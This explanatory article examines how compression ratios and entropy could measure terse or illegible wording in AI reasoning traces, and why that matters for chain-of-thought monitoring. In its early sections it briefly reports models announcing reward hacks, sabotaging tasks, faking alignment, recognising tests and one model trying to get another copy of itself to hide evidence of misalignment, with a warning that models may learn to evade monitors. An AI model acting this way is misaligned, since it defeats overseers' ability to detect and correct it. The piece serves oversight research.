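# Compression Ratios and Entropy as Measures of Shorthand in AI Reasoning Traces

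## What is a reasoning trace, and how could it turn into shorthand?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes as it works through a problem before giving its final answer. Since 2024 the leading developers have trained models to write such text at length, and on hard problems it can run to tens of thousands of words. Much of it reads like the rough notes of a person thinking aloud, but in places small words go missing, steps disappear, familiar terms take on odd meanings, and occasionally a passage makes no evident sense. Researchers have started to measure these changes with file compressors, counts of repeated wording and estimates of entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable a text is.

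### Tokens, traces and training

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word, and sometimes a few digits or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces both the trace and the answer this way, and it can use what it has already written in the trace when it writes the next token.

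*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by about forty researchers, describes the trace as a form of working memory. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which passes each token up through a fixed stack of layers. Only a written token can carry a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text at some point. On hard problems, the trace therefore holds information the model is using, though a person may not be able to understand it. Korbak and colleagues believe people mostly can, because models first learn language from human writing and tend to keep its habits.

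Models learn to produce long traces in a later stage of training. OpenAI, for instance, uses reinforcement learning to train its GPT-5 reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought before they respond. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the score depends only on the result, such as whether the number is right or the code passes its tests.

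Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, write this down formally. Call the problem x, the trace z and the correct answer y. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches y and 0 if it does not. The expected reward on a problem is then the probability that the model, written π, arrives at y:

π(y | x) = Σ_z π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

The sum runs over every trace the model could write. Each trace's contribution depends on how often the model writes it and how often it leads to the right answer. The formula has no term for grammar, word choice or readability, so a trace in plain English and a trace in fragments earn the same reward if they lead to the right answer equally often.

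A small model that Sullivan and Koller trained in this way on school mathematics illustrates how little the wording matters. In one problem, Siobhan has two fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The model wrote "2 - 25 = 23" and answered 23. The equation is false, but the reward depends only on the final answer, which is correct. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example traces token by token, would have penalised the error.

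Korbak and colleagues describe other influences on a trace's wording. Developers may reward a particular style or penalise length, and training for presentable answers can also affect the trace, since largely the same parameters produce both. Outcome-based training leaves room for the wording to drift, but how much it drifts is an empirical question.

### Why people read traces

The most obvious reason to read a trace is to find mistakes. Someone who sees only "23" can't know about the false equation behind it. Developers also read traces to catch misconduct. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit a flaw in their scoring, or sabotage a task, often write beforehand that they will do so, in words such as "Let's hack". Traces have also revealed that some models were only pretending to have the goals their developers wanted, that some tests were faulty, and that models had recognised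 some tests as tests.

There is some evidence that monitoring reasoning traces works. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied cases in which a model could exploit a clue only by reasoning in writing. The trace almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice that the model was using the clue. Companies now use such monitors as one of several safeguards. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists them alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. However, in its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) observed the model reasoning about the environment in which it was being tested. OpenAI itself had reported incidents that included the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR warned that further training might simply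 produce models that are better at getting past the monitor.

A human or automated monitor can only work with text it understands. In June 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Determining how much denser the text is requires a way to measure density.

People can't check for shorthand by reading every trace. In tests reported in *Capable yet Parsimonious* (Luo, Ren and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote an average of 27,851 tokens per competition mathematics problem, including the final answer. A thousand such problems come to about 28 million tokens, and a developer that wants to monitor a model through training and use has millions of traces to check. Korbak and colleagues call for measures of readability and suggest that a second language model could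 grade traces for clarity. That is feasible, but it takes a lot of computation, and the grader may be able to follow text that a person could not. A file compressor needs no second model or reference answer. It runs on an ordinary laptop and returns the same figure every time, so a developer could apply it to every trace from every stage of training and plot the results. It would be hard to know what the plot was tracking, because people use "shorthand" and "illegible" for at least five different changes in the text.

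### Five changes in the text

The mildest form of shorthand is a telegraphic style, in which the writer drops articles, auxiliary verbs and other function words. Luo and colleagues gave several models a murder mystery in which six guests move between rooms from six to ten in the evening. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labelled the four hours a, b, c and d and then wrote "Peacock lounge a ballroom b, study d with Green." This means that Ms Peacock is in the lounge during the first hour, in the ballroom during the second, and in the study with Mr Green during the fourth. A reader who knows the four labels can rebuild the full sentence fairly easily.

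Skipped steps make a trace harder to read, because the reader has to supply the missing reasoning as well as the missing grammar. Luo and colleagues print matched excerpts in which different models do the same task. In the two below, the models check that 420261 divided by 101 is 4161, and that a molecule with the formula C12H18O6 has 102 valence electrons (the outer electrons that take part in bonding).

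| Model | Division | Valence electrons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | `verify420261 /1014161 yes.` | `valence48+18+36=102` |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | `101*4161 = 416100+4161=420261 exactly` | `C12*4=48, H18=18, O6*6=36 total 102` |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | `101*4000=404000, 101*161=16261, sum=420261` | `12*4 + 18*1 + 6*6 = 48+18+36 = 102` |

Astra's division runs the divisor and the result together as "1014161" and shows no working. Its electron count makes sense only to a reader who already knows that each carbon atom contributes four electrons, each hydrogen one and each oxygen six. A third excerpt, from an algebra problem, is harder to check for errors. Astra's trace goes from "(b-c)(a+b+c-3)=0" to "so sum3", meaning that a, b and c add up to 3. That follows only if b and c differ, a condition that appears in both Sol's and Opus's traces. A reader cannot tell from Astra's text alone whether the model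 accounted for the condition or overlooked it.

Most of Astra's brevity seems to be of this second sort. Luo and colleagues divided traces into units by function, such as planning, calculating or verifying, and counted the characters in each. For most types, Astra's units were about as long as those of Sol and Opus, but there were far fewer of them, so Luo and colleagues call this "sparse externalization" rather than tighter phrasing. They cannot confirm that the text they studied, including all these excerpts, is the models' genuine reasoning, because the companies keep the original traces hidden.

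A trace written in a private vocabulary leaves no words out, but the reader does not know what they stand for. Sullivan and Koller give an example of "Claudish", a nickname for the prose style of Anthropic's Claude models: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, this means "Only owners can merge." The example illustrates Claude's general style and does not come from a particular trace. It is also only partly private, since programmers do say "land" when they merge a change into shared code. One of Sullivan and Koller's own models produced a case that is harder to spot. The problem describes a man who takes his newly adopted dog to a groomer charging $100, and the trace reads "The total cost of the dog is $100." The words and grammar are ordinary, but "the cost of the dog" here means the cost of grooming it. The model kept to this usage for several lines and still reached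 the right answer. One slip by a very small model is hardly a code, but *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), an essay by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, describes how it might become one: a word shifts slightly in sense, the shift grows over long training, other words follow, and eventually the model is writing a new language. The essay presents this as speculation, and as one of six possible causes of strange traces.

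Repetitive loops are the opposite of shorthand because they make a trace longer, though they can leave it just as useless to a reader. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave a small open model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, a competition problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. The model began sensibly, then restated the same points in different words, and finally repeated "the word is the same as the pair sorted" without ever moving on. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens occurs at least 20 times. By that standard, the model looped in 30% of its responses when the software always picked the most probable next token, compared with 4% for the larger model whose traces it had learned from.

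*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang et al., 2026) distinguishes loops of digits from loops of whole statements. Digit loops occurred in every type of model tested, while statement loops occurred mainly in reasoning models. On tasks chosen to provoke looping, one reasoning model with seven billion parameters produced statement loops 45% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a conventional model of the same size. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, two commercial models from 2025, produced them in about 0.3% of cases. The paper also found that models start repeating the same ideas before they repeat the same words, as OpenThinker did with its letters.

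The remaining category is apparent nonsense. Sullivan and Koller reprint a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning from METR's evaluation of the model. It contains the phrases "But forging above" and "Ear illusions" among stray quotation marks, then continues normally with "Now final code steps". No one has offered a translation, and it is unclear whether there is anything to translate. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Jose (2025) in which removing illegible passages from otherwise valid traces made models considerably less accurate, which suggests that the passages are useful to the model. 1a3orn suggests that some such text may be an accident of training, because reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, including any gibberish that happened to appear beside the good reasoning.

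A single trace can show several of these changes at once, and they can affect a measure of density differently. Dropping predictable words tends to make the remaining text harder to predict, while a loop produces text that is very easy to predict. Calling the price of a haircut "the cost of the dog" may barely change the measure.

### Shorthand and its readers

People write shorthand too, usually for good reasons. A doctor might write "Pt c/o SOB x3d, hx CHF" and expect any colleague to understand that the patient complains of shortness of breath for three days and has a history of congestive heart failure. The note is quicker to write than the full sentence and, on a ward, quicker to read. A patient who sees it may not understand it, or may take "SOB" for an insult. Even doctors can read the same abbreviation differently. "MS" means multiple sclerosis to a neurologist and mitral stenosis,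 a narrowed heart valve, to a cardiologist.

The colleague and the patient read the same note, so its compression ratio is the same for both. But only the colleague shares the writer's code, the abbreviations, conventions and background knowledge that the writer relied on. Similarly, a chemist can fill in the numbers missing from Astra's electron count, but most other people cannot. For anyone who hopes to supervise AI models by reading their traces, the terseness of a trace matters much less than whether they can fill in what it leaves out. Can a number calculated from the text alone show that a reader cannot do this?

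## What do entropy and redundancy measure in a text?

Information theory began as a way for telephone and telegraph engineers to work out how few signals a message needs. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Claude Shannon (1948) treated a text as the output of a source that picks symbols with certain probabilities, and asked how hard the picks are to predict. The calculation does not depend on what the symbols mean. Most measures of density in reasoning traces come from this theory, which also provides a precise way to describe a reader who does not share the writer's code.

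### Surprisal, entropy and redundancy

The surprisal of a symbol with probability p is −log₂ p bits. A symbol with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. A symbol certain to come next has a surprisal of zero.

Entropy is the average surprisal, with each symbol weighted by how often it occurs:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

One of Shannon's examples is a source with an alphabet of four letters. It picks A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/4, and C and D with probability 1/8 each, regardless of what came before. The surprisals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so

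H = ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per letter

These bits correspond to actual binary digits. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, each letter takes as many digits as its surprisal. A long text then averages 1.75 digits per letter, the lowest average possible with a lossless code.

Entropy is highest when all the symbols are equally likely. For four letters the maximum is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Redundancy is the proportion by which a source falls short of its maximum:

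R = 1 − H / H_max = 1 − 1.75/2 = 12.5%

Therefore, 12.5% of a text from this source is redundant. We can remove this excess by encoding the text in binary with the code above and then replacing each pair of digits with a letter (00 with A, 01 with B, and so on). The new text uses the same four letters and can be decoded without loss. It is seven-eighths as long as the original, so its compression ratio is 7/8.

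In real text, the probability of a symbol depends on what came before it. After a "q", an English reader expects a "u". The entropy rate takes this into account. It is the average surprisal of the next symbol for a reader who knows the preceding ones, in the limit as the known stretch becomes very long:

H = lim F_N as N → ∞, where F_N = average of −log₂ p(next symbol | previous N − 1 symbols)

English written with 26 letters and a space has an entropy of 4.76 bits per letter for a reader who knows only the alphabet. The entropy falls to 4.03 bits if the reader also knows how common each letter is, to 3.32 if they also see the preceding letter, and to about 3.1 if they see the preceding two.

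A single long text is enough to estimate a source's entropy rate H, because the text's total surprisal divided by its length is almost always close to H. But this works only if the source keeps the same statistics throughout and we know its probabilities. Both conditions are hard to meet for reasoning traces, because a model may switch from English to algebra to code within a page, and someone who has only the text doesn't know the model's probabilities.

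### A reader with the wrong expectations

Suppose a reader of the four-letter source has the probabilities in reverse order. This reader expects D half the time, C a quarter of the time, and A and B an eighth of the time each. The writer still uses the letters at their original frequencies.

| Letter | Writer's probability | Reader's probability | Reader's surprisal (bits) | Contribution to the average (bits) |
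|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/8 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3 | 0.75 |
| C | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.125 |

The reader needs 2.625 bits per letter on average. This average is the cross-entropy. If p stands for the writer's probabilities and q for the reader's, it is

H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The reader's surprisal at a symbol, −log₂ q, equals the writer's surprisal, −log₂ p, plus log₂(p/q). Averaging both parts gives

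H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The term D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of extra bits that a reader needs because q differs from p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the reader's probabilities match the writer's. In the example it is 2.625 − 1.75 = 0.875 bits. The reader would have done better with no expectations at all, since giving all four letters equal probability costs only 2 bits. (Many textbooks call D the relative entropy. Shannon used that phrase for something else, the ratio of 7/8.)

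The entropy term depends only on the writer, so it stays at 1.75 bits for every reader. The mismatch term measures how far a reader's expectations differ from the writer's. Calculating it requires the reader's probabilities, which the text does not contain.

Now suppose that the reader keeps the ordinary expectations, and it is the writer who changes, by adopting a private code that swaps A with D and B with C throughout. Anyone who knows about the swap can undo it, and *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* includes a proof that reversible recoding leaves the entropy of a source unchanged. The new text still has 1.75 bits per letter and 12.5% redundancy. But a reader who expects the old usage now needs 2.625 bits per letter, and nobody could tell this from the letter counts alone. (A swap of this kind is a simple cipher, a subject on which Shannon wrote separately.)

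The reader's average surprisal does not settle the matter either. Two bits per letter could mean that the writer uses all four letters equally often and the reader knows it, so there is no mismatch. It could also mean that the writer is the original source and the reader has no expectations, so 0.25 of the two bits comes from mismatch. To separate the two terms, we need both p and q. If the writer and the reader are both language models, we can estimate the mismatch by averaging the difference between the surprisals they assign to each token. A human reader's probabilities are much harder to obtain.

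A reader can also predict symbols without understanding them. A hospital clerk who has typed thousands of doctors' notes may fully expect "SOB" after "c/o" without knowing what either abbreviation means. The clerk's mismatch would be small, so a low D does not prove that a reader understands the text. A high D is better evidence that something in the code is unfamiliar to the reader.

### Shannon's guessing game

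In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated readers' probabilities by asking people to guess text. In one demonstration, a person guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time and was told the right answer after each mistake. The person guessed 89 of the 129 characters correctly. Shannon replaced those characters with dashes, so that "READING LAMP ON THE DESK" became `REA----------O------D---`.

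In principle the dashes lose no information, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses at the same points and could restore the whole passage. Shannon specified that the twin "must be mathematically, not just biologically identical". The line of dashes is an extreme form of shorthand, and the twin is a reader who knows the whole code. Another English speaker could fill in some of the gaps but would make mistakes wherever their guesses differed from the original guesser's.

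In the main experiment, the subject guessed each character until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of attempts. The 100 passages, each fifteen characters long, came from *Jefferson the Virginian*, a biography by Dumas Malone. The subject could consult a dictionary and tables of common letters and words. In a further test, the subject could see the preceding 100 characters of text, and the first guess was right 80% of the time.

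The number of attempts puts limits on the entropy. If qᵢ is the share of characters that took i guesses, then

Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

The upper limit holds because the list of guess numbers is a recoding of the text that the twin could reverse. The lower limit strictly applies only to a perfect guesser, though Shannon's rough calculations suggested that it still held for imperfect human guessers.

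With 100 characters of context, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Compared with the maximum of 4.76 bits, they imply a redundancy of between 73% and 87%. Shannon estimated roughly 75%. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual modern summary of about 1 bit per letter and 80% redundancy. Shannon's earlier estimate, from 1948, was only 50%, but it left out patterns longer than about eight letters.

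The probability model in this experiment was a person. According to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019), Shannon's wife was apparently the only subject. Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper limit they measured directly from all the data was about 1.41 bits per character. Keeping only the 1,000 best sessions and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22. Estimates from random sets of 100 sessions mostly fell between 1.12 and 1.47, which shows how unreliable small samples are. The researchers could not check whether participants were native speakers or stop them from looking up the sentences, but the result is close enough to Shannon's to suggest that his figure was not due to chance.

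Ren and colleagues also describe a 1978 experiment in which Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character in a text, so that their bets revealed the probabilities they assigned. Twelve people did this for the same passage from the Jefferson biography, so the spread in their results, from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character, came from differences between the readers.

Software can make the predictions instead of a human reader. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992) built a model that predicted each word from the previous two, using counts from 583 million words of text. They tested it on the Brown Corpus, about a million words from documents published in 1961, which they had kept out of the training data. The cross-entropy was 1.75 bits per character, which matches the entropy of the four-letter source only by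 coincidence. A standard file compressor, which starts with no knowledge of English, needed 4.43 bits per character on the same corpus. Brown and colleagues explain that a model's cross-entropy is an upper limit on the true entropy, and that the excess measures how inaccurate the model is.

Better models have not produced a final value for the entropy of English. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured English text with four language models of one to eight billion parameters. With 100 characters of context, the results were within Shannon's limits. On web pages, though, the cross-entropy per character was still falling slowly at around 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off. Poems were harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. Scheibner and colleagues say it is unclear whether differences like this come from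 the texts themselves, which would be entropy, or from what the models saw in training, which would be mismatch. The same uncertainty applies when a reasoning trace has a high cross-entropy under another model.

### How redundancy helps a reader

Redundancy wastes storage, but it lets a reader repair gaps and errors. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* gives the example of the telegraph, which with efficient coding could have carried English in about half the time. Operators sent ordinary spelling, and a reader could reconstruct a message from context even if a sizable fraction of the letters arrived wrong.

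Errors are much harder to notice in an efficient code. In the binary code for the four-letter source, the message AABA becomes 00100. If the third digit flips, the receiver gets 00000, which decodes as AAAAA. That is also a valid message, so the receiver sees no sign of an error. Shannon describes a code by Richard Hamming that avoids this by adding three check digits to every four message digits. If one of the seven digits is wrong, the pattern of failed checks shows the receiver which one to correct.

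Written-out arithmetic has a similar redundancy. Claude Opus 4.8 checked its division by writing out two partial products and their sum, so a mistake in any of those numbers would conflict with the others. GPT-6 Astra wrote only "yes", so a reader has no numbers to compare.

A reader can use redundancy only if they know the patterns behind it. A doctor, unlike most patients, can correct a misspelled drug name from the rest of the note. The redundancy also has to relate to what the reader needs to recover. A model stuck in a loop may repeat a sentence for pages, which makes the text extremely redundant, but the repeats only help the reader recover that sentence, not the steps the model left out.

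Shannon's examples of the two extremes of redundancy in English were Basic English, which has a vocabulary of 850 words, and James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. Passages get longer when translated into Basic English because it often takes several of its words to replace one that it lacks. Joyce enlarged the vocabulary, supposedly packing in more meaning.

### Three quantities called "entropy"

Papers on language models use "entropy" for three different calculations, which can give very different results for the same text. Suppose a writer repeats the sequence AABACABD forever, and the reader is the one from the earlier example, who expects D most often and ignores order.

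| Quantity | What the calculation requires | Result (bits per letter) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency entropy | The finished text | 1.75 |
| Next-token entropy | The writer's probabilities at every step | 0 |
| Cross-entropy under a reader's model | The finished text and the reader's probabilities | 2.625 |

Frequency entropy is the entropy formula applied to the proportion of each token in the finished text. Half the letters in the repeating sequence are A and a quarter are B, as in the original source, so its frequency entropy is the same. The calculation ignores order, so shuffling a trace into nonsense leaves its frequency entropy unchanged. Frequency entropy also depends on length, since a text of 100 tokens cannot exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits per token. Comparing a short trace with a long one can therefore be misleading. Other estimates from finished text treat the model as a source with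 fixed statistics. Scharringhausen (2026) takes this approach in *Entropy in Large Language Models* and finds that language model output has less entropy per word than written or spoken English.

A model's next-token entropy measures how open the choice is just before the model writes a token:

h = −Σ p(v | text so far) log₂ p(v | text so far)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, including those the model does not choose. In the repeating sequence, only one token is possible at each point, so the sum is zero. For a real model, calculating the sum requires the model's probabilities, not just the text. The sum can also be high for trivial reasons, such as a free choice between "so" and "therefore".

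Cross-entropy is the average surprisal, under a reader's model, of the tokens that actually appear. It can differ from next-token entropy even when both come from the same model. Scheibner and colleagues calculated both for each of their models on human text. For three models, the two measures agreed closely when the context was long. For Alibaba's Qwen3, next-token entropy was consistently lower than cross-entropy, which means the model was more confident about the next token than its accuracy justified.

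Entropy figures are also easy to misread because they come in different units. Zhong and colleagues measured 925 Reddit stories with a 70-billion-parameter model and report a cross-entropy of 2.56 nats per token. A nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, equals about 1.44 bits, so the figure is 3.69 bits per token. At three to four characters per token, that is roughly 0.9 to 1.2 bits per character, in line with Shannon's estimate. Comparing 2.56 directly with Shannon's 1.3 bits per character would make the stories seem twice as dense as ordinary English.

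### Kolmogorov complexity

All three quantities depend on probabilities, which can come from counts, a model or a person. In the 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov and others defined a measure of a single text that doesn't use probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. A short program can print a sentence repeated a million times. A short program can also print the first million digits of π, even though the ten digits occur about equally often, so their frequency entropy is close to the maximum.

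No program can calculate this length for every text. If one could, a short program could use it to find the first text with a complexity of more than a million bits and print it. That short program would describe the text in far fewer than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

Compression still gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that prints a text, because a compressed file and the software that unpacks it together form one such program. A text that a compressor fails to shrink may have a pattern the compressor cannot detect, as the digits of π do. The choice of programming language can also change that shortest length by up to a fixed number of bits. This is negligible for a text millions of characters long, but for a trace of a few hundred words it can be larger than the differences a researcher wants to measure.

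## How is a compression ratio computed, and what distorts it?

A lossless file compressor rewrites a text in fewer bytes and can restore it exactly. The more repetitive the text, the smaller the compressed file, so the size of that file gives a quick estimate of redundancy. For a reasoning trace, the size depends partly on how the model words its reasoning, but also on the trace's length, the number of digits in it, the alphabet, and the compressor.

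### How DEFLATE works

Researchers who compress model output usually use gzip or zlib. Both are wrappers around the same compression method, DEFLATE, which *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification version 1.3* (Deutsch, 1996) describes in full.

DEFLATE has two stages. In the first, the compressor takes the next three bytes (in plain English text, a byte is one character) and searches for the same three earlier in the text. If it finds no match, it writes out the first byte unchanged, as a "literal", and moves forward by one. If it finds any, it picks the longest match and replaces the repeated string with a pointer, which gives the number of bytes to copy and how far back to start. A pointer can copy between 3 and 258 bytes and reach back at most 32,768 bytes, a range called the window. The copy may overlap the text it is producing, so a trace stuck in a loop shrinks to almost nothing.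 For example, after "XY", a pointer that copies five bytes from two bytes back appends "XYXYX".

The second stage is Huffman coding, which gives short bit patterns to common symbols and longer ones to rare symbols, as in the code for Shannon's four-letter source. For a long text, the compressor counts the literals and pointers, builds a table of codes from the counts, and stores the table with the data. For a short text, the table would take up more space than it saved, so the compressor uses a fixed table from the specification. In the fixed table, every ordinary letter, digit and punctuation mark takes 8 bits, as it does in the uncompressed file, so all the savings in a short text come from pointers.

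### A worked example

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, print part of a trace by Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The puzzle describes people who change clothes according to numbered rules, and the model goes through the rules one by one to confirm that none of them changed a character's underwear. Four items from its list make a line of 62 characters:

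`rule 11 didn't, rule 12 didn't, rule 13 didn't, rule 14 didn't`

With the fixed table, DEFLATE stores the line like this:

| Part of the line | What the compressor writes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | Block header | 3 |
| "rule 11 didn't, " | 16 literals | 128 |
| "rule 1" | Copy 6 bytes from 16 back | 14 |
| "2" | Literal | 8 |
| " didn't, rule 1" | Copy 15 bytes from 16 back | 15 |
| "3" | Literal | 8 |
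| " didn't, rule 1" | Copy 15 bytes from 16 back | 15 |
| "4" | Literal | 8 |
| " didn't" | Copy 7 bytes from 16 back | 14 |
| (end) | End-of-block marker | 7 |
| Total | | 220 |

Most of these pointers take 7 bits for the length and 7 for the distance. A length of 15 costs one bit more, because it shares a code with 16 and the extra bit tells them apart. The total of 220 bits fills 28 bytes, with four bits left over. The compression ratio is then

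r = compressed size / original size = 28 / 62 = 0.45

This line's ratio depends on the wrapper, even though the compression method is the same. A zlib file adds 6 bytes for a header and a checksum, which raises the ratio to 0.55. A gzip file adds at least 18 bytes, which raises it to 0.74.

Each further item on the list would add 16 characters to the text but only 23 bits to the compressed size, a ratio of 0.18. The longer the model continued, the closer the overall ratio would come to 0.18.

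If the model had written "glim" instead of "rule" throughout, the file would still be 28 bytes, just as swapping the letters of the four-letter source left its entropy unchanged. DEFLATE has no dictionary of English, so an invented word takes up no more space than an ordinary one of the same length.

### Papers that invert the ratio

Kaiser and colleagues divide compressed size by original size, so denser text has a higher ratio. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), which measures how varied a model's arguments are, instead divides original size by compressed size, so a higher ratio means more repetition. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) describe the ratio in words as compressed over original, but their formula and tables use original over compressed. *The Evolution of Language in Social Media Comments* (2024) uses a score that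 approaches 1 for highly repetitive text, as one minus the compressed-to-original ratio would.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, use a different denominator. They split the text into tokens before applying gzip, and calculate the original size as the number of tokens multiplied by the bits needed to pick one token from the vocabulary. Measured this way, gzip's ratio averages 0.77 on chatbot conversations, although they give its usual ratio as about 0.33.

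Suppose a text of 1,000 bytes, made up of 250 tokens, compresses to 400 bytes. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, each token counts as 15 bits, and the four conventions give these results:

| Formula | Result | A higher figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed / original | 0.40 | Denser text |
| Original / compressed | 2.50 | More repetitive text |
| 1 − compressed / original | 0.60 | More repetitive text |
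| Compressed bits / (tokens × 15) | 0.85 | Denser text |

All ratios below are in the first form, converted where necessary, unless the token-based scale is named. For plain English text, multiplying the ratio by eight gives bits per character. Deutsch writes that English usually shrinks by a factor of 2.5 to 3, or a ratio of 0.33 to 0.40. That is about 3 bits per character, roughly three times the usual estimate of the entropy of English. DEFLATE cannot detect most of the redundancy in English, which comes from sources such as grammar and meaning.

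### Stronger compressors

LZMA2, the method behind the 7-Zip program, also looks for repeated strings, but it can search the whole file. A language model can compress English text further because it has learned the patterns of the language before it processes the file. Turning its predictions into a compressed file requires arithmetic coding, which represents a whole text as a single number between 0 and 1.

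An arithmetic coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurs and repeats the process for the next one. For the four-letter source, A has the interval from 0 to 0.5. If B follows, with probability 1/4, the interval narrows to between 0.25 and 0.375. Its width is 1/8, the product of the two probabilities, and the three bits 010 are enough to identify it. Three bits is also the sum of the surprisals of A and B. Huffman coding needs at least one bit for every symbol, whereas arithmetic coding can use 0.15 bits for a token with a probability of 0.9. The file's length is therefore within a bit or two of the text's total surprisal under the model. Someone who only wants the ratio can add up the surprisals without producing a file.

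*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) compared the three kinds of compressor on the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia. The language models could process only a short stretch of text at a time, so the researchers also cut the text into 2,048-byte pieces and compressed each separately.

| Compressor | Whole text | 2,048-byte pieces |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 0.323 | 0.481 |
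| LZMA2 | 0.230 | 0.500 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | – | 0.089 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | – | 0.083 |

The language models' advantage comes from what they learned in training. Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes, and including them in the compressed size would raise its ratio from 0.083 to about 140. Training on one kind of data can also make a model compress other kinds poorly. A small model trained only on Wikipedia achieved 0.170 on this text, but it made image data more than twice as large. Gzip, which isn't trained on any data, still shrank the images by about 30%.

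A language model used as a compressor is thus a reader in the sense of the previous section, and its ratio depends partly on any mismatch between its predictions and the writer's. Rinberg and colleagues showed how large this mismatch can be. They trained a separate small add-on for Mistral-7B, an open model, on conversations about each of ten topics. On the same set of new conversations, the model's average ratio on the token-based scale was 0.18 without an add-on, 0.13 with add-ons for the wrong topics, and 0.09 with the add-on for the right topic.

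Gzip and a language model can therefore rank two texts differently by density. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports gzip ratios of 0.541 for human text and 0.587 for machine-written text, which makes the machine text look denser. But the machine text was easier to predict for GPT-2, an early language model, with a perplexity of 30.2 against 40.0 for the human text, or about 4.9 and 5.3 bits per token. Both results can hold if the machine text repeats its own phrases less but uses more conventional English. A difference in length could also produce a gap in gzip ratios this small.

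### The effect of length

Short texts score as denser than long ones because headers and code tables take up a larger share of a small file, and because the compressor has little to copy from near the start of any text. GPT-6 Astra's electron count, `valence48+18+36=102`, is an extreme case. It has 19 characters and no repeated three-character string, so zlib outputs 27 bytes, a ratio of 1.42. Kaiser and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 to avoid such figures.

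On Wikipedia, cutting the text into pieces raised gzip's ratio from 0.323 to 0.481 because gzip had less earlier text to draw on. Repeated file headers don't explain the increase, since Delétang and colleagues counted the header only once for all the pieces. LZMA2 beat gzip easily on the whole text but did slightly worse on the pieces, where its ability to look back further didn't help. Length also affects language models, which adapt to a text as they process it, and their ratios improved over the course of each piece.

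Shaib and colleagues studied the effect in news summaries. They took 500 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, had six language models summarise them, and compressed all of each model's summaries together as one file. They did the same for the articles and for summaries written by journalists. Then they cut every text to the length of the shortest one for the same article and repeated the measurement. These are some of the results, converted to compressed over original size:

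| Text | Average length (words) | Ratio at full length | Ratio after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists' summaries | 52 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| StableLM | 133 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Original articles | 452 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

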